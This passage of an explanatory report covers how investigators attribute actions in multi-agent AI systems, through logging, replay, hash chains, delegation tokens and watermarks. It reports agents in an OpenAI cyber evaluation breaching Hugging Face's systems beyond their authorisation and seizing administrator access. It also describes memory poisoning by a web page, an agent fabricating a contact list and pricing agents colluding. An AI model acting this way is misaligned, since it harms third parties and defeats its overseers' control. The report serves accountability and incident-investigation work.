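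Even with the full text, it may be unclear which document steered the agent, since a log might list forty documents in the payment agent's input without indicating which mattered. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditable Agents* that a trace typically records what each step did but not what it relied on, so investigators have to infer the dependencies. The document may not even be in that run's log. Chu (2026) warns in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a malicious web page can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later, with nothing unusual to detect at either point.

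Agents can also influence one another without exchanging a message. Reid and colleagues describe a case from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital environment. While four agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. The agents then took the file as proof that the list existed and spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it did not. An investigator who read only the agents' messages could easily have missed the file that sustained the error.

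At the next handoff, the reason for choosing a tool often disappears. The payment agent may have picked the outside developer's skill from several candidates while it was running. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records an agent's call to an outside service, but not that another agent had started the task or that the skill was selected during the run. Logs also need to include failed attempts. If the payment agent first tried a skill that rejected the new account number, then switched to one that didn't check it, a log containing only the successful payment would not show the rejection.

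Finally, the bank receives an order with a valid credential. If the company's agents share one credential, the bank can identify the company but nobody inside it. The skill's developer and the bank keep their own logs, which the company may be unable to match with its own.

### Who did it, and for whom

Reid and colleagues distinguish two easily confused kinds of attribution. Causal attribution identifies which agent or step caused an outcome, while principal attribution identifies the person or organisation (the principal) on whose authority an agent acted.

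A company can know which step introduced an error without knowing who was using the agent, or the reverse. For instance, its logs may show which tool call introduced the wrong account number, but not which employee was using the agent, because twelve employees share the login it ran under.

According to Reid and colleagues, principal attribution (identifying whom an agent acts for) fails within a company when several people or agents share a credential, when an agent serves several people without recording whose task it is doing, or when the company's identity system doesn't link the agent to an accountable owner. They think mature technology can already close all three gaps. Attribution is much harder on the open internet, where no one has the standing to issue identities to every agent. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human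 principals behind more than 1.5 million agents.

Tracing an action to a person doesn't prove that the person approved it. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, a buyer lowers a procurement agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The buyer is clearly the principal, but had already withdrawn the agent's authority to spend that much.

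An agent without permission to do something can also ask an agent that has it, and the second agent may treat the request as legitimate. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The log then correctly lists the second agent and its owner, though the owner may have known nothing about the request. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) includes "authority escalation" and "attribution dilution" among the failures that can occur at the boundaries between agents, and proposes tree-shaped records that keep each action connected to the delegation behind it.

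### Six full chains out of ten

Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how well a system preserves these connections. Both use an action's responsibility chain, which runs from whatever carried out the action back to the person who started it. For a payment in the example, the chain has six members: bank, tool, skill, payment agent, coordinating agent and manager.

attribution completeness = actions with a fully recovered chain / all relevant actions

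attribution chain depth = total number of chain members recovered / all relevant actions

Suppose the company examines ten payments and recovers the full chain for six of them. It can calculate completeness from that, but depth also depends on how far the other four chains go.

| Number of payments | How far the record leads back from the bank | Members recovered per payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
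| 6 | To the manager | 6 | 36 |
| 2 | To the payment agent | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | To the tool | 2 | 4 |

Attribution completeness is 6/10, or 0.6, and chain depth is 48/10, or 4.8. If all four broken chains had lacked only the manager, the depth would have been 5.6. If they had all stopped at the bank, it would have been 4.0. Completeness would still be 0.6 in both cases, although the company would have to repair one link in each broken chain in the first case and nearly all of them in the second.

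The count stops at the first gap. If the record of a payment includes the bank, the tool and the manager but not the skill, only the bank and the tool count, so the payment contributes 2. The manager is not counted because, without the skill in the record, nobody can show that the manager's request led to this particular payment.

Depth is easy to misread because it also depends on how long the chains are. A simple system with three members per chain and perfect records scores 3.0, well below the 4.8 of a company that lost the trail in four cases out of ten. It makes more sense to divide the depth by the true average chain length, which gives the company 4.8/6, or 80 per cent. But an investigator may not know the true length. Both measures therefore suit tests in which engineers send known payments through a system and check what they can recover.

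Nian and colleagues treat completeness as one of the conditions for a system to be auditable, and use depth only as a diagnostic. Neither measure shows where a mistake occurred, so a company could score 1.0 for completeness and 6.0 for depth and still not know where the wrong account number came from.

### Three ways to lose the cause

Reid and colleagues identify three reasons why causal attribution fails in a system with several agents. The record may be incomplete or scattered. It may be complete, but the decisive step is hard to find. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions, which they call diffuse causation. They describe the first two as problems that better record-keeping can solve, which seems too optimistic when the record is already complete, though right when it is incomplete.

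Better records solve the first problem almost by definition. If the software had saved the email along with the summary, staff could see what the coordinating agent left out. But the recording has to be in place before the accident because, as Nian and colleagues point out, nobody can later recover information that no program recorded and that left no other trace.

Agents make even this part difficult. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) compares four kinds of decision system against six groups of information that a good decision record should contain. A system of fixed rules fully supplies five of the six by design, while a system of agents fully supplies none, because the decision, evidence and responsibility are spread over several agents and outside services. These scores come from one independent researcher's analysis of system designs, not measurements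 of working systems, so the large gap between them matters more than their exact values.

Even when the record is complete, the step where a payment visibly goes wrong may be a poor place to look for the cause. A wrong number may appear at step 31 because of something that happened at step 2, and the steps in between may all be sensible responses to it. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a system with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

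### Asking a model to find the mistake

Few people want to read hundreds of pages of logs, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset called Who&When, with annotations identifying the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases but the right step in only 14.2 per cent. Some methods did worse than random guessing, and even reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 were not accurate enough to be useful.

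These methods had extensive logs to work from, so missing records can't fully explain the low scores. This is the main reason to doubt that record-keeping alone solves the second problem. Calling a step decisive means claiming that the outcome would have been different if that step had been different. A log covers only the run that happened, so the model has to infer how the alternative would have gone.

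*TRAIL* (2025) instead tests whether models can find and classify every error in a trace. The benchmark contains 148 traces with 841 annotated errors in more than 20 categories, from planning mistakes to misuse of tools, according to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), which uses it to test a newer method. Some traces come from a multi-agent research system and others from a single coding agent, whose traces are much longer. The best model in 2025 reportedly scored about 11 per cent.

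The benchmark's traces contain nearly six errors each on average, so a model that found them all would still have to work out which ones caused any failure. An agent can make a mistake, correct it two steps later and fail for an unrelated reason.

Both sets of scores are baselines from the spring of 2025, and today's models would probably do better. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) mentions newer systems, some trained on runs with deliberately planted faults and others that score a step by whether changing it repairs the run. The paper's own method combines tamper-evident records with reruns. On teams of agents solving school mathematics problems, it reduced the error of a model acting as judge roughly threefold. In tests on incidents modelled on public records of robot accidents, it correctly blamed nobody for some genuine accidents, while the judges always named someone.

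These results aren't directly comparable with the Who&When scores because the tasks and measures differ. But the tendency to always name an agent is still worrying, because a finance manager who asks a model which agent was at fault will probably get a name even when there is no good answer.

### Rerunning with one step changed

An investigator can carry out another run instead of imagining one. In Du and Chen's method, every agent signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it is acting on. For the misdirected payment, the investigator would follow these references back from the bank order and collect every message that leads to it.

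The program then discards messages whose effects never reached the payment. Suppose the coordinating agent had also sent a wrong account number, but the payment agent had already taken one from the forged email. The program would discard the coordinating agent's message because it didn't affect where the money went. Among the remaining messages, the program looks for the smallest sets whose removal would have prevented the payment. It also considers missing actions, such as a checking agent's failure to stop the order. Finally, it reruns the task with each suspected cause changed, and reports the cause only if the risk of the bad outcome falls by a margin fixed in advance.

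If the company controls every component and can repeat a run exactly, it can test each suspected cause with one rerun. With a commercial model whose outputs vary, the company needs many reruns and gets a statistical answer.

Rerunning steps this way can be expensive. If staff change each step of a 40-step run in turn and rerun it 100 times, they need 4,000 reruns. Each rerun starts at the changed step and so covers about half the run on average, which makes the total work equal to about 2,000 full runs. At €0.50 per full run, the bill is €1,000, which is reasonable if €40,000 is missing but not if only €40 is.

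Testing pairs of steps costs far more. Forty steps make 780 pairs, so rerunning each pair 100 times takes 78,000 reruns. On average, about two thirds of the run remains after the earlier of the two steps, so the reruns are the equivalent of 52,000 full runs and cost €26,000. Du and Chen note that finding actual causes is computationally hard in general, and their program searches exhaustively only within the part of the record that leads to the outcome. A company could save money by having a model pick five suspicious steps and rerunning only those, but it would miss the cause if the model didn't pick it.

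Someone also has to decide what should replace the original step. Deleting the forged email, replacing it with a genuine one, and replacing it with an unrelated one are three different experiments, much as different ways of "removing" part of a neural network are. The reruns also need a simulated bank so that they don't move real money.

Du and Chen also identify two limits on what a rerun can prove. First, their method can clear an agent completely only if all influence between agents went through the recorded messages. It would have missed the empty file in the AI Village unless somebody had also recorded changes to the shared files. Second, one agent can frame another. For example, a dishonest developer's skill might follow the rule "If the coordinating agent has sent a message, pay the thief and cite that message; otherwise behave normally". Deleting the coordinating agent's message prevents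 the theft, so the rerun correctly identifies that agent as a cause even though it is innocent.

Du and Chen separate involvement from culpability. Under their method, an agent is culpable only if it was involved and also broke a duty registered beforehand. This protects the coordinating agent from blame for involvement alone, but reruns are then not enough to establish who was at fault.

### When no step was decisive

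Reruns help when the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to find. They help much less when the cause is spread across many steps.

Suppose the company's system pays without a phone call to the supplier if a payment's risk score is below 50. With all the relevant details, the forged request would have scored 60. Five agents handle the file in turn, and each leaves out one minor detail, such as the late hour at which the email arrived. Each omission is reasonable and lowers the score by 4:

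60 − (5 × 4) = 40

The payment goes out. Staff rerun the task with one detail restored, and the score is 44, so the payment goes out again. With two details restored, the score is 48 and the payment still goes out. The score reaches 52 and triggers a phone call only when three are restored, so no single omission or pair of omissions made the difference.

The third agent's omission took the score from 52 to 48 only because that agent came third. If it had kept its detail, the other four omissions would still have brought the score down to 44, so its omission was not decisive.

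Du and Chen's method does give an answer in such cases. An agent's degree of responsibility is

1 / (number of messages in the cause + number of other factors held at their actual values)

using the set that gives the highest result. Here the smallest sets that prevent the payment contain three omissions, and nothing else has to be held fixed, so each of the five agents gets 1/(3 + 0), or one third. These numbers add up to more than 1 because they are degrees of responsibility and not shares of the loss.

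Even a perfect log couldn't improve on this answer, because the difficulty is in the structure of the events. The staff in this example already know what every agent did and exactly how much each omission lowered the score. They can show that the five agents together caused the payment, and Reid and colleagues conclude that this is the only kind of attribution possible in such cases.

Real cases will be less tidy because agents also respond to one another. Reid and colleagues describe sellers' agents that set prices in an online marketplace. Each agent learns from experience that competitors match its price cuts and often follow its increases. Prices settle well above the competitive level, even though nobody told the agents to collude and the sellers exchanged no messages. An investigator could read every price change and find only sensible reactions to the previous one.

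Reid and colleagues therefore suggest that companies assign accountability to particular roles in advance, so that it doesn't depend on finding one decisive agent afterwards. In the invoice example, one obvious candidate is the person who set the limit at 50. That decision passes the counterfactual test on its own, because a limit of 35 would have led to a phone call despite all five omissions. But a log of the agents' run might contain only the number, not who chose it.

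## Can a past run be reconstructed from records or by repeating it?

The reruns described so far assume that staff can restore the agent to its state that morning and start it again. Engineers call this replay and routinely use it to find faults in ordinary software. Replay is much harder with language models. A company can save the prompt, the settings and the model's name, run everything again the same afternoon, and get a different answer.

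One reason a rerun can differ from the original run is that sampling makes new random draws. This makes rare errors especially hard to reproduce. If an agent uses the wrong supplier's number once in a thousand runs, 200 reruns have an 18 per cent chance of producing the error at least once. Staff would need about 3,000 reruns for a 95 per cent chance.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the draws, since the software then always takes the token with the highest score. But that reproduces the original run only if its temperature was zero too. For other runs, the software can compute its random numbers from a recorded seed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open program for running models, does this. It adds a random number *g* to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total:

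chosen token = the *i* with the largest *z*ᵢ / *T* + *g*ᵢ, where *g*ᵢ = −ln(−ln *u*ᵢ)

Here *u*ᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that the program calculates from the seed. With this choice of *g*, each token is chosen exactly as often as it would be in ordinary sampling, but the same scores and seed always give the same token.

Customers of commercial models have less control. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes a seed setting that makes outputs "(mostly) deterministic" and a fingerprint that changes when OpenAI alters its configuration. Microsoft warns that answers can vary even when the seed and fingerprint are the same. According to Real Python, Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6, so customers can't set it to zero.

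### Adding the same numbers in a different order

Even at temperature zero, two runs can differ because of rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits. Suppose a computer keeps three. It adds 4 to 1,000, gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. If it then adds another 4, the total is still 1,000. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits and have the same problem:

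(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to affect any of the digits that the computer keeps for 10²⁰, so it disappears.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab (September 2025), adds eight numbers whose exact total is zero in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different results. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first. Every later token is then generated from different text.

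In most cases, the order changes because a server handles several customers' requests together, in a batch, and chooses the fastest way to divide up the sums for a batch of that size. With many requests, one processor might add up all the numbers for a single request. With only a few, the server might split each sum among four processors and then add the four subtotals, which changes the rounding. A common but usually wrong explanation is that a graphics chip (GPU) has many processors that finish at unpredictable times. He tested this by repeating the same large multiplication a thousand times on a GPU, and the result was identical every time.

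A customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was. The customer cannot record this, and to recreate the original batch, the provider would have to keep other customers' requests as well.

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

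That difference is harmless, but others affect whether an answer is right. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that varying only the server's load changed SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

### The price of identical answers

The remedy is to add up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The lab measured the slowdown on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, which took 42 seconds instead of 26 to write 1,000 short answers. Later that month, LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34 per cent for its own version in SGLang.

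Other developers have since adopted the idea. vLLM, another widely used program for running models, has a batch-invariant mode for certain Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *Vosti* that DeepSeek built the technique into the training software for its V4 model.

The slowdown can be much larger than the early figures suggest. Xin and colleagues ran two models on four GPUs each and found that the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took roughly 1.6 to 10 times as long per token as the standard settings. Their own system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps the fast methods of calculation but fixes the few choices that depend on the batch. If others can reproduce these results, the slowdown will become a weak reason for not offering exact replay.

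These modes also don't always deliver identical results. Besides changing the batch size, a server may process a long prompt in pieces or reuse work from an earlier request that began with the same text. Qin and colleagues varied all of these and compared the models' raw scores bit by bit. On Llama 3.1-8B, three of the four deterministic configurations they tested matched every time. On Gemma 3-4B, all four had mismatches in every type of test. A small mismatch in the scores often leaves the text unchanged, so these results don't show how often a replay would produce different text. A company that wants to rely on exact replay has to test it with its own model.

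*BlockLock* (2026) objects that batch-invariant methods slow down every request, including those that nobody needs to reproduce, and proposes a system that protects only selected requests. This works well for planned experiments, but the purchasing company doesn't know in advance which payment it will have to investigate after an accident, so it would probably have to select every payment.

The software used to run a model can also affect its output, so a record that names only the model is incomplete. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) ran the same models in several programs, using batches of four requests. One model scored 74.1 per cent on school mathematics problems in one program and 78.6 per cent in another, while a second model's scores differed by only 0.2 points.

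### Retired models and changed databases

Even with exact arithmetic, a run can't be repeated once the model is unavailable. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-5 and o3, along with models customers have fine-tuned from them, to shut down on 11 December 2026. Its standard interface will then stop accepting requests for them, though some customers may be able to keep access by paying for dedicated capacity. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice, which is enough time to move to another model but may be too short for a dispute about an old payment.

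Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It could therefore still rerun a retired model, but customers would have to ask it to.

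The agent's surroundings change too. By the time staff investigate the €40,000, somebody may have corrected the supplier database and deleted the email. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the tools return frozen responses. If a live rerun ends differently, the agent may have behaved differently, or the database may have returned different data.

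A controlled replay needs saved responses. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores each one under a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from the request. When the agent makes the same request during a replay, the program finds the matching hash and returns the stored response. If the agent makes a new request, such as looking up a supplier that it did not look up the first time, there is no stored response, and somebody has to decide what the program should do.

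*The Log is the Agent* stores the model's responses in the same way, so the replay doesn't need to run the model. This makes the replay reliable but limits what it can test. Staff could learn whether their software turns a given tool call into a given bank order, but not whether the model would make that tool call again. *NovaFabric* (2026) also offers replay from stored responses. It doesn't claim to reproduce calls to a remote model exactly, because providers' models change over time and the same prompt next month "is a new experiment". *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) runs the model again and reports how often the model's new actions match the recorded ones.

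### What a successful replay establishes

Suppose the company runs an open model on its own machines, replays the payment exactly, and gets the same wrong account number. Staff then know that the recorded inputs, settings and weights were enough to produce the error. They no longer need to suspect that a colleague changed the number after the agent finished. If the replay had produced the right number, they would know that the record was wrong or lacked something that affected the result.

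The successful replay doesn't explain the error, though, because it only repeats a computation that nobody understood the first time. Staff still don't know whether the email, the earlier lookup or an odd phrase in the instructions caused the error.

But staff can now experiment with much less computing and storage. They can recompute any activation inside the network, so they don't need to have saved it. With the seed fixed, one rerun without the email is enough to test its effect on this particular payment, although they still need many seeds to learn how often the email misleads the agent.

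### What an entry has to contain

Staff need good records to replay a run, and when replay is impossible, the records are all they have. Nian and colleagues distinguish between a log that mentions an action and one that contains enough to reconstruct it. For example, a log entry may show that a database query took place but include neither the query nor its result, so the action can't be reconstructed from it.

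The table lists what the company would need for a full trace of the payment.

| Contents of the entry | What staff can establish |
|---|---|
| Time, run, step, and the earlier step that started this one | Where the payment belongs in the sequence of events |
| Agent, the person or organisation it acted for, and the limits of its authority | Who requested the payment, and whether the agent had permission to make it |
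| Model version, instructions, software, seed, and the settings actually sent | Which system to run again |
| The full input, or a reference to a stored copy | Whether the forged email reached the agent |
| The tool, its arguments and its result | Which account number the database returned, and which one the agent used |
| Checks, approvals, refusals and retries | Whether an earlier attempt failed, and who let this one through |

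A single item missing from a log can make a question impossible to answer. Suppose the company has a rule that a manager must approve any payment to a new account. If the log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell an approved payment from an unapproved one, whatever else the log contains. Nian and colleagues prove this in general and call such a rule undecidable from the record.

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, with conventions that help programs from different makers keep compatible logs. It gives each task an identifier, and each step in the task has its own identifier and a reference to the step that started it. The conventions for AI systems add common names for items such as the requested model, the tool and the number of tokens. But in the 2025 versions, recording the text of prompts and answers was optional, so a company could follow the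 conventions and still have no copy of the email.

Storage is a fairly weak objection to fuller logs. Suppose each of a run's 40 steps adds 2,000 tokens to the agent's input. Saving the whole input at every step would take 1.64 million tokens, or about 6.6 megabytes at OpenAI's rough figure of four characters per token. Most of this is repeated text. If the software saves each piece once and refers to it by its hash, the run takes up about 0.3 megabytes, and a million such runs would fit on an ordinary disk.

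Privacy is a stronger objection, because a log detailed enough for an investigation may also contain bank details, passwords and private messages. *Chronicle* (2026) removes sensitive values before writing to the record. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes Brian Kuan's open-source logging package of the same name, which stores hashes and a redacted summary instead of the raw values. The package finds sensitive data by looking for common formats, so it could miss a secret in an unusual one.

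Both approaches make replay harder, since nobody can rerun an agent on a hash. The hash can still prove that a copy of the email from another source matches the original. Hashing hides long, unpredictable texts well, but not an amount such as €40,000, because anyone can hash every likely amount and look for a match. A reasonable compromise is to keep only hashes in the log and store the full text separately, with stricter access and an earlier deletion date. But once the company deletes the text, it can no longer replay the run.

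Somebody then has to read the log. The agent behind the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 took about 17,600 actions, and Help Net Security calculates that reading one per minute would take twelve days without a break. Programs can do part of this work by checking every entry against fixed rules, such as the one about new accounts, but they find only the kinds of mistake that somebody wrote a rule for.

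### A chain of three entries

A detailed log is weak evidence if somebody could have edited it before the investigation. Kuan's package makes edits detectable with a hash chain, in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one.

A toy version that is easy to check by hand computes each new fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 31, adding the number in the new entry, and keeping the last three digits. The first entry has no predecessor, so the calculation uses 0 in place of a previous fingerprint.

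| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent opens email 212 | 31 × 0 + 212 = 212 | 212 |
| 2. Agent copies account number 845 | 31 × 212 + 845 = 7,417 | 417 |
| 3. Agent sends payment 360 | 31 × 417 + 360 = 13,287 | 287 |

Suppose an employee wants to hide the mistake and changes the account number in the second entry to 119, the supplier's real number. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 31 × 212 + 119 = 6,691, so the fingerprint should be 691, but the log has 417. If the employee also replaces 417 with 691, the third entry's fingerprint no longer matches, because 31 × 691 + 360 = 21,781 gives 781 and the log has 287. To hide the edit, the employee would have to recalculate every later fingerprint as well.

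The toy rule is easy to cheat because account number 1845 gives the same fingerprint as 845. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one.

However, an employee who controls the whole file can recalculate the rest of the chain to make it consistent again. Only someone who kept the old final fingerprint, 287, can tell that the new one is wrong. So Help Net Security's description of a chain as proof against alteration holds only if somebody else has a copy of that number or the employee can't rewrite the later entries.

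### Entries that nobody wrote

The same employee could delete the second entry. The payment's fingerprint then becomes 932, the last three digits of 31 × 212 + 360 = 6,932. The log now has two entries, with fingerprints 212 and 932, and passes every check. A chain shows that the remaining entries fit together, but not how many there should be.

Help Net Security describes a partial solution in which an outside witness regularly stores the log's number of entries and latest fingerprint. A witness that had stored "3 entries, 287" would notice that the log now has two entries and ends in 932. The witness has to be independent because a customer has no reason to trust numbers the company stored itself. Kuan plans to fund his work by running a witness service, so he would benefit if companies wanted one, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

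The witness can't detect the deletion of an entry if the employee deletes it before the witness next records the log's fingerprint. If it records one every hour, up to an hour of recent entries can be changed without detection. It also can't detect a payment that the agent sends but never logs, because it would just store the fingerprint of the incomplete log.

In such cases, it is better to have another program write the log and to give the agent no access to it. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. It checks each tool call, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed, hash-chained entry in every case. Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond.

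Aegis can record only the calls that pass through it, so an agent with another route to the bank would leave no entry. The company can look for such gaps by comparing the log with records that the company doesn't control. If the bank statement contains a payment with no matching entry, either the log is incomplete or somebody paid by another route. This comparison works well for payments but less well for actions that leave no outside record, such as reading a confidential file.

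### On whose behalf

Even a complete log can't show which of four agents made a payment if they share a credential. The NIST requirement quoted earlier comes from its security principle SA-8(22), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SA-8(22) Accountability And Traceability*. Under that principle, systems should also record the relevant sequence of actions and protect the record from changes. According to the principle, tracing is easier when each program has only the permissions it needs. If only one of the four agents can pay new suppliers, staff know which one to investigate when such a payment is questioned.

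Identifiers that work only inside one company don't help the bank or the supplier. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers for dealings between organisations, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier shows the other party that it is dealing with an AI agent, and may include details such as who runs it. Nian and colleagues point out that the paper outlines possible mechanisms but doesn't build a complete system.

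An identifier alone doesn't show that the agent had permission to act. Tobin South and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with authenticated delegation, which extends the methods websites use to let people log in through another service. The invoice case would use three digitally signed tokens (small electronic documents, unrelated to the tokens of text). One identifies the finance manager and another the agent. The third, a delegation token, records that the manager allows this agent to pay invoices of up to €50,000 until Friday. The bank checks the signatures and limits before it pays, and keeps the tokens with its record of the payment.

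This would identify both the agent and the manager even if the company lost its own logs. But as Nian and colleagues note, the tokens cover only the moment of authorisation. They don't record what the agent did afterwards, such as retrying a failed payment or passing the task to another agent. They also don't show that the manager wanted this payment to go to this account.

Permission can also change while an agent is at work, as when the buyer in the earlier example lowered a spending limit during a negotiation. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, recommend treating authorisation as revocable at any time. In practice, this means using short-lived tokens or checking authorisation again before each important action. They also call for records that let investigators follow an agent's identity and authority from one system to the next.

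Standards in this area are at an early stage. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for AI agents. The paper proposes a project but sets no requirements.

Anyone can run an open-weight model as an agent without giving it an identifier, and no provider can require one. A bank can address this by refusing every payment order that lacks a valid delegation token, whatever model is behind it. A public website has a harder choice, because an agent can pose as an ordinary visitor, and requiring everyone to identify themselves would take away human visitors' anonymity.

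### Marks on the output

When a text or picture has no log, people can still look for marks in the output itself. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice that readers don't notice but a program can detect. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* for 3 November 2026, text from Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 carries a watermark on certain platforms.

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a well-known method in 2023. Before the model picks each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a "green" part and the rest. It then raises the scores of the green tokens slightly. Anyone with the key can later count the green tokens in a text. If half the vocabulary is green each time, an unmarked text of *N* tokens should contain about *N*/2 green ones, and the detector measures how far the actual count *G*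 exceeds this:

*z* = (*G* − *N*/2) / √(*N*/4)

For 130 green tokens out of 200, *z* is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. Fewer than 1 in 50,000 unmarked texts would score that high. If someone rewrites the text so that only half the tokens keep their marking, the expected count falls to 115 and *z* falls to 2.1. About 1 in 50 unmarked texts would score that high by chance, which is far too many to justify an accusation.

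The method also needs a long text and some freedom in word choice. An account number is only a few tokens long, and favouring green digits would send the money to the wrong place. Watermarks are therefore nearly useless for tracing tool calls. A watermark can also depend on how the software samples. Anthropic notes that text from Sonnet 4.6 might not carry the watermark if the customer changes settings such as the temperature.

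Nian and colleagues describe a related method for teams of agents, in which each agent leaves its own pattern in the text. In tests with four to six agents, it assigned 82 to 87 per cent of tokens to the right agent without using logs. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, it scored only 21 to 24 per cent for naming the right agent, while other methods scored at most 4 per cent. Random guessing among five agents would be right 20 per cent of the time, so this result is of little use to an investigator unless the measure is stricter than it sounds.

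A camera, editing program or AI service can attach a signed provenance label to a file. The label records the file's origin and later changes, and includes a hash of the content and a digital signature. The best-known standard is C2PA, from a group of technology and media companies. If someone alters a picture without updating its label, the hash no longer matches. But a screenshot of the picture doesn't include the label, and many websites remove labels when people upload files. The signature proves who signed the label and that the file hasn't changed since, but it doesn't prove that the signer's account of the file's origin is true.

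Open-weight models are the hardest case for both watermarks and labels. In Kirchenbauer's method, the sampling software adds the watermark, not the weights, so anyone who runs the model can switch it off. A label depends on the software that saves the file, and the user can replace that too. Unmarked text might therefore come from an open-weight model, a marked model whose output was partly rewritten, or a person.

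## What did investigators find when they traced agents' real actions in 2026?

OpenAI's agents accessed other organisations' systems without permission several times in 2026. In the best-known case, an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, eleven days passed between the first recorded action and the discovery that the agents were OpenAI's. For RubyGems, a public library of software packages, the same discovery took about four months. Hugging Face had a record of what the attacker did, and OpenAI had a record of which agents it was running, but at first nobody compared the two. The difficulty of explaining neural networks had little to do with the delay at Hugging Face.

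### An attack with no known owner

Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers, detected the intrusion partly with a language model that sorts its security alerts. It announced the attack on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company already knew that autonomous agents had carried out the whole attack and had reached some internal datasets and credentials. It did not know whether the agents used a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model with none. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement.

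OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached its data. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on 19 July led its staff to unusual activity in the company's own research systems. They linked this activity to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit software flaws, but still saw no connection with Hugging Face.

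OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, after OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on another company's service and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging*, calls this exchange his favourite detail of the story.

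This is strong evidence because credentials are long random strings, so two companies are very unlikely to find the same ones by chance, and each company had collected its evidence before it knew what the other had. But the discovery depended on luck. OpenAI's staff were trying to cancel some credentials, not to find out who had attacked Hugging Face. If the agents had left no copies behind, the two investigations might have continued separately for much longer.

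### Warnings that nobody connected

OpenAI could have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a shared software service as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the service had broken down, staff found that somebody or something had gained administrator access to it. They took the service offline and repaired it, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The first recorded action against Hugging Face came on 9 July.

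Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. It also says that its incident-response leaders did not know about the message board at the time, or did not see why it mattered.

In June, OpenAI's staff had linked the odd behaviour to the right internal evaluation, but the finding did not reach anyone who understood its significance. More detailed logs would not have solved that problem.

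The agents also shared a credential for the software service, which OpenAI had given them to install packages. The company removed the credential from new research work in early July. Until then, the service's own records had the same gap as those of the four purchasing agents.

### Rebuilding the attack from two sets of logs

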